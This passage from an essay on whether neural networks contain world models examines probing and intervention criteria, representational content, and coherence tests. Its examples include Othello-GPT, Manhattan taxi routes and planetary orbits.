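Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, largely avoids the question of history by stipulating a task, consisting of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Like Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, Harding splits the network at some layer into an upstream and a downstream part. The activations passed between them represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

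A probe tests the first requirement. Its expected cross-entropy on held-out inputs, in bits, is at least H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activations h are known. Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about Z.

To test use, the experimenter changes an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding calls this change an "ablate" intervention. For example, a model that has to supply the verb after "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number leaves each at 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, its output may be worse, but the change is in tense, so it isn't evidence that the model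 was using number.

Such side effects are a risk because one pattern of activations can carry several kinds of information. The activations that carry the number of "man" and "children" may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence. Removing the number may then scramble the structure as well, and the model could get the verb wrong for that reason. As a control, Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the intervention. Experimenters cannot check every property, so they have to choose those that could plausibly help explain the behaviour. They can also compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

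The test for misrepresentation uses inputs on which the model fails. The experimenter shifts the activation towards the true value of the property, again without changing other information, and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If BERT fails because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then shifting the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun should raise the probability BERT assigns to the sentence being grammatical.

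All of this depends on choosing good probes. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic the downstream layers perform, but not which properties those layers extract from the activations, or how. Harding treats probes as proxies for the ways the layers might extract a property, and requires an intervention to work on every plausible proxy. Provisionally, a probe counts as plausible if it is linear and no smaller probe of the same kind performs as well.

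These limits resemble the format criterion's restrictions on g, but they are guesses about what the later layers can decode, and evidence about a particular network could overturn them. If a network's later layers turn out to decode a nonlinear signal, the experimenter should switch to a nonlinear probe. Under the format criterion with linear probes, the same discovery would count against attributing a world model to the network.

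In practice, the experimenter trains several probes and treats them as a sample of the plausible ones. The evidence for a representation therefore comes in degrees, and Harding lets the threshold depend on what we want to explain.

### Tracing a wrong output to a wrong state

Millière and Buckner discuss grammatical number in more detail. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. A probe can show whether the activations at some layer carry the subject's number, and an intervention that erases this information can show whether the model relies on it. Lasri and colleagues did this with a language model and found that its verbs agreed with their subjects less reliably afterwards.

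Now suppose that the input is "The key to the cabinets" and the model wrongly prefers "are". The experimenter first checks what the probe reads. If it reads "plural", the experimenter shifts the activation towards "singular", keeps the other information intact and lets the model finish. If the model now prefers "is", Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that the original error was a misrepresentation. Other results would point elsewhere:

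| What the probe reads | After a shift to "singular" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| plural | the model prefers "is" | the state misrepresented the subject's number |
| plural | the model still prefers "are" | later layers relied on something else, or another state carried the same error |
| singular | no shift needed | the state was correct and the error arose later, or the probe misread the state |

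This result is much more informative than a probe's score because it separates a network that misrepresents its input from one that represents its input correctly but misuses that representation. An aggregate measure of how well a simple function fits would show the first and third rows only as slightly more or less error.

But the procedure needs an independent standard for what the state is about. The intervention shows that moving the state from "plural" to "singular" turns "are" into "is". The same would happen if the state were about the verb that the model is going to produce. On that reading the state was accurate, since a plural verb was coming, and the model can no more be mistaken than the frog whose state is about flies-or-bees. The model's training counts against this reading. It learned from real sentences, in which verbs mostly agree with their subjects, so a state that tracked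 the subject's number would have reduced its errors. Millière and Buckner accordingly treat the test as a diagnostic to apply once a theory of content is in place. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that an adequate theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, but that misrepresentation doesn't determine content.

Yetman goes further and leaves out misrepresentation. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, if exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. An accurate representation can still lead to failure, and an inaccurate one can lead to success. Someone who aligns a perfect map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is right about the highways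 and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also call the misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, though their standards for belief already include accuracy.

The two maps show that errors and failures can occur without each other, so there is good reason not to infer a misrepresentation from a bad output alone. They don't show that a state could represent the streets without being capable of being right or wrong about them. Calling the second map wrong about the side streets already assumes that it is about the side streets. An experimenter may be able to leave misrepresentation off a checklist, but a claim that a network contains a model of the board still presupposes that the model could be wrong about the board.

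Yetman's other complaint, that Harding's tests assess one task at a time, is more damaging for world models. A person can use a map of Toronto to get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre or between any other two points, and much of what the map explains is this range of abilities. A state that helps answer only one question is closer to an entry in the answer table for the three towns. So anyone who claims a world model on these grounds should run the tests across many tasks that depend on the same facts.

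### When the relations among states carry the content

So far each state has had its own content, such as "plural", but much of what a map conveys lies in how its parts relate to one another. Shea's theory allows for both cases, because internal states can stand in exploitable relations to the world through correlation, as smoke does to fire, or through correspondence, where relations among the states mirror relations among things.

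The best-known definition of a world model in terms of content and use comes from Yildirim and Paul. In the published version of their article, they require a world model to be both "structure-preserving" and "behaviorally efficacious". Their preprint explains the first requirement as a homomorphism, like the one between temperatures and the heights of a thermometer's column. According to a passage that Williams quotes, the second means that the model should enable accurate planning and high-reward actions in the real world. The definition therefore excludes a structure that matches the world but doesn't help the system plan or act.

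The content-and-use criterion also rules out some correct answers as evidence of a world model. In 2023 Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. An answer based on a model of how objects respond to forces would not depend on which of these words the question used. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, given how words occur together in text, a method that works less well for rarer phrases. If so, GPT-4's success on the first question did not depend on its internal states matching the physics.

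Yildirim and Paul allow the match to be partial. A coarse simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a finer one. How much structure a system needs to preserve depends on its tasks, so they expect language models to acquire only partial world models.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that models are tools and that "the map does not know the way home". This is a fair objection to the claim that a language model has knowledge, but not to the claim that its states have content, since a map can be wrong about a street without knowing anything. A related worry, harder to dismiss, is that this content may depend on people. A paper map is about a city because people made it and read it, and Goddu and colleagues insist that language models perform our tasks and none of their own. Supporters of the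 content-and-use criterion can answer that a network's later layers read its internal states, and that training put those states there whether or not anyone looks at them. It is less clear whose standard of success applies to language models than to Othello-GPT, because the task a language model performs is disputed.

A rat's place cells illustrate how a brain could exploit a correspondence. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory links. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network offline and use the links to find the shortest route to a goal. The links are useful because they match the layout of the environment, so a poor match would produce worse routes.

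Correspondences between a network's internal states and the world are so common that finding one shows little. Williams therefore divides exploitation into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its tasks when that relation matches the world more closely.

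Williams borrows an example from Shea to explain causal sensitivity. Neurons differ slightly in colour, so someone could pair the neurons in a person's brain with nearby objects so that, for example, darker neurons go with taller trees. The correspondence would be perfect, but no process in the brain takes these colour differences as input. The colours therefore represent nothing, even though the neurons may all affect behaviour in other ways. Many interventions on language models miss this distinction because they change a single activation and observe the effect. This tests whether the network responds to that activation, but not whether it responds to the relation between two activations.

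Causal sensitivity isn't enough either. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might even respond to those distances between patterns. But the asteroids don't affect whether the frog eats, so the match does not explain the frog's success.

The three-town example shows why success relevance has to be tested on suitable tasks. Suppose that B's stored coordinate drifts from 30 km to 34 km while the town stays where it is. The reported distance from A to B is now wrong by 4 km. But the system still correctly answers that B is nearer to A than to C, and that answer flips only once the coordinate passes 35 km, the midpoint between A and C. A researcher who tested only which town is nearer to B would find that small mismatches make no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the system's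 success does not depend on the correspondence.

### Capital cities and vector addition

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters solve simple relational tasks. One prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation, which changed the output that the activation would have produced from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

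The experimenters then added the vector from the Polish case while the model was processing other countries. The result was Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. A toy example with two numbers shows how one vector can work for every country. If Poland is at (2, 1) and Warsaw is at (2, 4), adding (0, 3) to Poland gives Warsaw. If China is at (5, 2) and Beijing is at (5, 5), adding the same vector to China gives Beijing. The relation between a country and its capital then corresponds to a fixed step in the space of activations.

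Williams reports that adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, it often raised the correct city's rank among the model's predictions without making it the top answer. The method failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. At most, we can conclude that vector addition is one part of how these models find capitals, and that it works much better for some countries than for others.

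Williams presents the study as a hint of causal sensitivity. He also makes what he calls a somewhat speculative suggestion, that the model might work out the step from France to Paris and then apply the same step to Poland. Its processing would then clearly respond to a relation between two activations. But the results also fit a simpler mechanism, in which the model detects a request for capitals and adds a vector stored in its weights. This mechanism acts on one country at a time without comparing France with Paris, much like the network that looks up each city's time zone from its longitude. Both mechanisms make the model's answer depend on the vector, so the intervention can't show which one the model uses.

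Success relevance needs different evidence, because the study did not vary how closely the activations matched the world. The activations might match the real pairs of countries and capitals, or they might match the pairs of words that tend to occur together. These patterns agree for most countries, so only exceptions can distinguish them. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and comparing the effects on performance. If fitting the real capitals has the larger effect, the network is exploiting a correspondence with geography. The outcome also depends on what counts as good performance, which depends on the model's task.

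### What an intervention can miss

This approach relies mainly on interventions, which can mislead. A change in the output may show only that a state lies on the path from input to output. Suppose an Othello network has a state that only raises the score of one move, D3. If D3 happens to be legal on the altered board the experimenter had in mind, switching that state on could look like changing the network's representation of the board. To rule this out, the experimenter can test many moves and positions. A state about tile E6 should affect every move whose legality depends on E6, across many positions, and leave other moves unchanged. Even so, Millière and Buckner accept that decoding and intervention alone cannot distinguish a representation from a mere causal mediator.

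An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Networks often contain backups, so removing one state may change nothing even if the network normally uses it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, yet both were causes. Experimenters can check for backups by rerunning the same input, removing each suspected state separately and then all of them together.

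Defenders of this view also have to concede that, for maps and other structural representations, the use condition includes a fact about format. For a network to exploit a relation among its states, its later layers need an operation that acts on that relation, such as comparing two activations. A format determines which operations a system can apply directly to its representations.

The concession is limited, because although the network needs an operation that suits its encoding, the encoding need not be linear or easy for people to read. The review network with its sentiment signal scrambled, for example, could still pass every test of use. The criterion also fits Mallory's suggestion that one network may contain several vehicles and formats, since it can be applied to each vehicle by checking whether the network has the operations to exploit it. Format then matters because of what it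 allows the network to do. If two networks did equally well with equally good operations, a simpler-looking encoding would not make one of them a better candidate for having a world model.

The answer table for the three towns shows what this leaves out. Each entry can be right or wrong about a distance or a nearest neighbour, provided that a designer or a learning process gave it that job. The system consults the entry, and the answer is correct because the entry matches the road. The table therefore contains nine representations by the information and use conditions. But the system never compares entries with each other, so it exploits no structure among them, and the table is not a world model on Yildirim and Paul's definition. Yetman would deny that the entries are representations at all, because he treats look-up tables as the main alternative to representation. His reason is that they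 cannot deal with new inputs, which is a weaker objection here because the list of questions is fixed and the table covers all of it.

If B moves to 50 km from A and someone updates only the entry for the distance from A to B, the table gives 50 km from A to B but still gives 30 km from B to A. Each entry still has a content, and the system still uses each one to answer the corresponding question. The information and use conditions don't require the two answers to describe the same road.

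## The case for coherence: a world model must hold together across situations

A traveller who looks up the distance from A to B in the half-updated answer table will notice nothing odd until they also look up the distance from B to A and see that no road fits both answers. Under the coherence criterion, this inconsistency is enough to deny that the table models the road, regardless of what its entries are about or how it stores them.

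*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests for networks that predict sequences. If two histories lead to the same state of the world, exactly the same futures are possible after each. If they lead to different states, some future is possible after only one of them. A network whose outputs fit one world should reproduce both patterns, and an experimenter can check this from the outputs alone.

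### A road with four towns

The example now has a fourth town, D, at the eastern end of the road. A traveller starts in A, and each move takes her to the next town east (E) or west (W).

| Current town | Legal moves | Town after E | Town after W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | B | none |
| B | E, W | C | A |
| C | E, W | D | B |
| D | W | none | C |

This is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite list of states and a rule that determines the next state for every legal move. Othello is another, with board positions as its states. On the road, the histories E and EEW both end in B.

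Suppose a network learns from lists of moves, without the names of the towns. It predicts E at the start and then always predicts a return to the previous town, giving W after E and E after W. A common test, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, counts how often a network's top prediction is a legal move. This network scores 100%, because every stretch of the road runs both ways and so every prediction is legal. But it predicts from the last move alone and doesn't track where the traveller is.

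The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and compares the continuations that the network accepts after each. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a small threshold (1% in the main experiments). The turn-back network accepts W but not E after the history E, and E but not W after EEW. Both histories leave the traveller in B, so the network fails the test.

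The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states, such as E, which ends in B, and EE, which ends in C. Both moves are legal from either town, so no single move separates them, but some two-move sequences do. EE is legal from B but runs off the road from C, while WW is legal from C but not from B. (The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states.) The turn-back network accepts the same sequences after both histories (W, WE, WEW and so on), so it fails to distinguish B from C.

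The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of the true separating sequences that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own separating sequences that are correct. Two histories that reach the same state have no true separating sequences, so the compression score for such a pair is 1 if the network treats them alike and 0 if it doesn't. The reported scores are averages over many pairs.

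Neither test is enough alone. A network that accepts both E and W after every history treats all histories alike, so it passes every compression test and fails every distinction test. On a road with a thousand towns, this network would wrongly allow a move in only two of them.

Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a network gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever moves have been played. Its prediction is legal in more than 99% of states, although it encodes nothing about the board and its distinction recall is zero. They also prove that a network that gets the full set of legal moves right after every possible history has recovered the automaton completely. But a network can come very close to perfect on legal moves without coming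 close to recovering the states.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For a realistic case, the experimenters took the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides and computed routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. A state is a pair of current intersection and destination, giving about 21 million states. One network learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The largest network had 1.5 billion parameters.

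On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from the last layer.

| | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
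| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid trips, 10% chance | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, 50% chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The compression test is strict, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of a network's street map is wrong. For each pair of histories, the experimenters sampled 30 continuations and counted the pair as a failure if even one turn was rejected. If the continuations averaged 50 turns and rejections occurred independently, one rejection in about 2,200 turns would be enough to lower the score to 0.50. When the experimenters compared only the next turn, the random-walk network's compression score was perfect.

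Similar caution applies to the distinction scores of the other two networks. A driver who knows every street but always takes the shortest route would give almost no probability to other legal turns, so she would also score badly on recall. Part of the gap between these networks and the random-walk network may therefore come from what each had to predict. That is a weaker explanation for failures on compression, where the driver would do well because she would choose the same turns however she had arrived at the intersection.

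Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions imply. Their procedure keeps the real intersections and adds real streets until the directions include an impossible turn. It then adds a false street, choosing the one that allows as many of the remaining directions as possible. The resulting map of Manhattan for the random-walk network contains streets labelled north-west that head east, and others that would have to pass above other streets.

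A network with a correct map might produce a similarly distorted drawing if it made occasional random errors. To check, the experimenters added random errors to routes from the true map, at the network's own error rate, and drew the map again. The result was much closer to the real map. This control rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but a network with a good street map might also occasionally represent its position incorrectly. Its later directions would then fit a different corner, and the drawing procedure would add a false street to connect the two places.

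The detour tests don't depend on drawing a map. At each turn, with some fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and let it continue. (Quanta Magazine describes this as blocking 1% of the streets, but all the streets stayed open, and 1% was the chance of a forced turn at each step.) The shortest-path network's training routes average roughly 38 turns, and with a 1% chance per turn, about 68% of trips of that length would contain no detour. The network completed 69% of its trips, so apparently a single forced turn was enough to make most of the others fail.

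This is the best evidence for the coherence criterion, because anyone with a street map would have handled the forced turn easily. One can object that a route with a detour is unlike anything in the model's training data. Supporters of the criterion would answer that the purpose of a map is to let its user cope with unfamiliar histories.

However, the random-walk network still completed 97% of trips when each turn had a 50% chance of a detour, although its compression score was only 0.50 and its map had flyovers. So incoherence of this kind does not always make a network fragile. In these experiments, resistance to detours was more closely associated with telling states apart than with treating equal states alike.

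### Othello and seating puzzles

The two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained scored very differently on the same tests. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on those measures. When the experimenters replaced moves at random, with a 10% chance per turn, the championship network completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic network completed 97%.

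Millière and Buckner cite this work, along with a finding that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", as evidence against a single, globally consistent board model. Vafa and colleagues' results support that reading only for the championship network. They report that the synthetic network recovers the true world model. However, the compression test used only boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards were probably early positions.

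The championship network's score of zero also needs careful interpretation. Strong players ignore many legal moves, so a network that predicts their play may give a legal but weak move a probability below 1%, which the test counts as rejecting the move. The order of earlier moves may also hint at who is playing, so two histories that lead to the same board can justify different predictions about what a human will do next. Neither explanation accounts for the illegal moves that followed forced ones.

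Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to eight large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. In these puzzles, a state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" allow the same single arrangement, so any further statement should be acceptable after both or after neither. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score of any model was 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

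### What a network carries over to new tasks

The 2024 tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines how a network handles a new task. The reasoning is that scientists use a world model to draw conclusions from very little data, so how a network generalizes from a few examples should show which distinctions it relies on.

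On the four-town road, a researcher would label each town 0 or 1 by coin toss, then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small sample of histories, each paired with the label of the town where it ends. The network would then predict the labels of other histories. The researcher would repeat this with new coin tosses, starting from the original network each time. If the network generalizes by town, E and EEW will get the same label every time, while E and EE will get the same label only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, with 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one.

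They ran the test on similar roads with two to five positions, adding a third move for staying put. All the networks predicted legal moves every time. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An older recurrent design, which updates one running state as it reads, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

On Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game did not help on this measure. But in the same paper, when the experimenters fine-tuned both copies to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the trained copy was right 96% of the time and the untrained copy 75%. Training had evidently left something in the network that helped with questions about the board, even if the coin-toss labels did not reveal it. Those labels covered only short openings made by reordering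 the same ten moves, a narrow sample of the game.

Networks were more likely to make the error of giving two different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, a network often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. In the road example, this would amount to sorting the towns into a western end, an eastern end and a middle.

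That sorting would not be enough to make correct predictions, though. A traveller in "the middle" who moves east may or may not have reached the end, so a network that lists the legal moves correctly after every history must respond to the difference between B and C somewhere in its computation. The coin-toss procedure measures how readily the network uses that difference on a new task, which is a narrower question than whether it responds to the difference at all.

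In the experiment that attracted the most attention, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in unseen orbits. The experimenters then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The experimenters fitted a formula to the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

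A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so watching orbits could not reveal it. The experimenters therefore supplied two force readings from every test system, which left only how force changes with distance to work out. A simple method that compared each case with the most similar known ones, using the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law all five times.

In a smaller trial, three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received ten force readings from each of five orbits, without being told what the numbers represented. Most of their predictions were poor.

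Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the planetary failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 (1 is perfect), and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without reliable positions, the network could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

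Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors no longer built up. What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use the last 100, a linear probe recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the probe recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. They call the first network Keplerian, because it continues an ellipse, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions.

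This diagnosis is convincing, but it is an incomplete rebuttal. The evidence for a Newtonian model comes from linear probes, not from new tasks. The sun's mass is also the same in every simulated orbit, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which makes the force much easier to encode.

The Keplerian network raises a deeper problem for the coherence criterion, because a network can be consistent about orbits without representing forces. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law both fit the training data, but a test that assumes Newton's states will fail a network that has learned Kepler's ellipses perfectly. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter must choose a world model to test against. A poor score may therefore mean that the network has a different world model, or that it has none.

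### Maps, orreries and simulators

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes Jacob Andreas's scale of models, which runs from look-up tables through maps and orreries to simulators. The scale helps show how far these tests reach. A map of the four-town road shows which towns are neighbours. An orrery can also be set to B and run through E, E and W to arrive at C. A simulator can also close the road between B and C, which makes D unreachable from A.

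Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not require simulation and place their own definition at the level of maps. The compression and distinction tests go one level further, because a network that passes them responds correctly to any sequence of legal moves. They do not reach the level of simulators, because the rules never change. The detours do not reach it either, because they override the driver without changing the streets. Permanently closing streets would be a harder test, since the network would have to change its map.

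Some researchers think that only the upper levels should be called world models. Craik's small-scale model was for trying out actions, which a static map does not allow. Tenenbaum (2026) groups world modelling with causal reasoning and social cognition as capabilities that lie outside language. Andreas's talk *Language Models as World Models*, about whether text-trained networks represent the world a text describes, opens with a story in which Janet plans to buy Jack a top. Penny objects that he already has one, and the listener has to continue the sentence "He will …". A sensible continuation requires imagining a purchase that hasn't happened and working out what Jack would do about it.

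Millière and Buckner say that meeting this stronger demand involves simulating future states, inferring unobserved causes and evaluating counterfactuals, all without acting. They see no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board states to play out sequences of moves. It may instead have learned a policy that maps the current position directly to a prediction.

But Othello-GPT has little to gain from looking ahead, because its task is to predict legal moves, whether or not they win. Planning also depends on more than the model. An earlier work also called *World Models*, from 2018, divides an artificial agent into a large network that learns how its environment behaves and a small controller that learns to act with that network's help. Without the controller, the large network would still predict the environment but would not plan. It therefore makes sense to require simulation, but not planning,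 of anything described as a simulator.

A network can also produce good outputs without planning. The shortest-path taxi network appeared to plan routes very well, but it did poorly when forced to make a wrong turn.

### Partial models, faulty maps and large tables

An obvious objection to the coherence criterion is that a partial model is still a model, just as a street map with one misplaced bridge is still a map. The local world models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect to find in general-purpose systems are partial in the same way.

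Supporters of coherence can accept this if the claim comes with limits. The shortest-path network might have a model that holds along efficient routes and fails elsewhere. That is useful to know, but saying "the network has a map of Manhattan" would be misleading. The compression and distinction scores can help find the limits if researchers report them separately for different kinds of state. Vafa and colleagues did a little of this and found that compression got worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

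People's models are faulty too. In the blog post *Do Humans Really Have World Models?*, Miessler argues that someone with little training in physics will have a wrong picture of how things work. The post offers no experiments, but few would dispute the example. If any inconsistency disqualified a model, most people would have no model of physics, and perhaps none of their own city.

This is a good objection to requiring perfect coherence, but the degree of coherence still matters. A person who gives two incompatible distances can usually see the problem once someone points it out, and will then revise at least one of them. The answer table for the three towns can't do this. A more reasonable criterion would be based on how often a system's answers conflict and whether it can repair the conflicts.

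The most serious objection, which applies to tests of behaviour in general, is that a lookup table can pass them. The tic-tac-toe table that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg decline to call a model is perfectly accurate, and a table can be perfectly coherent too. On the four-town road there are 28,656 possible histories of up to 20 moves, counting the empty one. A table listing the legal moves after each history would pass every compression and distinction test within that range. A program with four states and a rule for moving between them would also pass, so no test of outputs in that range could distinguish the two.

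Whether a network could pass these tests by memorization alone depends on its size and the number of cases it would have to store. In the Manhattan data, roughly 20 trillion different 40-turn routes start from a single intersection, far too many for a network with 1.5 billion parameters to store one by one. If such a network passed the tests on long, randomly chosen routes, it could not be relying on a complete lookup table. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", a machine that converses by looking up replies in a vast database. Language models memorize some of their training text, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that is not in it. This argument rules out only a complete table. A network could still combine many small tables and local rules, and its outputs alone may not show this.

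Failing the tests is also ambiguous, because later layers may misuse an accurate internal state. In the shortest-path taxi network, the current intersection could be read from the last layer 91% of the time, yet a single detour usually ruined the route. The network may not have used the location, or it may have used it together with a faulty record of the streets. Finding out which would require changing the location inside the network and seeing where the next directions lead.

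## What the Othello experiments show under each criterion

Researchers have edited the internal states of networks that predict Othello moves and observed how the predictions change, so we can compare the three criteria on the same evidence.

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty tile so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

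A single move can recolour discs several tiles away, so a disc's colour depends on much of the game's history, not just on who placed it.

### The original experiment

Li and colleagues trained one network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, holding back the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top predicted move was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the random-games network, 5.17% for the championship network, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

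To check for memorization, they trained a further network on games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On sequences that it had never seen, the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it was not recalling stored games. (Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the boards may have come up in training.)

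They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error across all layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe may have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network, a concern that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. The control with an untrained network partly addresses this concern, because the nonlinear probe did hardly better than a linear one on that network. But the control is not conclusive, because training might have arranged information about the moves in a way that made the board state easier for the probe to compute.

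The edits are better evidence. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions from legal play and 1,000 that no legal game could reach, and for each they edited the random-games network's activations to change one tile. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-scoring moves, and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. The unreachable positions matter most, because no training game could have supplied the right answer for them.

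Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of each tile in turn and measured how much the probability of its preferred move fell. In their examples from the network trained on random games, the tiles with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. A state that only raised the score of one move would not produce this pattern. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect of a network that predicts strong players' moves.

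### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same random-games network and changed only the labels. The probes classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, or "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the best linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

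A little algebra explains the jump. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours. Let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then c = m·p:

| Disc | Ownership m | Turn p | Colour c |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine, Black to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| yours, Black to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| mine, White to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
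| yours, White to move | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

A linear probe that reads colour from m and p would need weights a and b and a constant k such that am + bp + k is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. The two white rows require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, and adding these gives k < 0. No k satisfies both conditions, so no linear probe can read colour from m and p.

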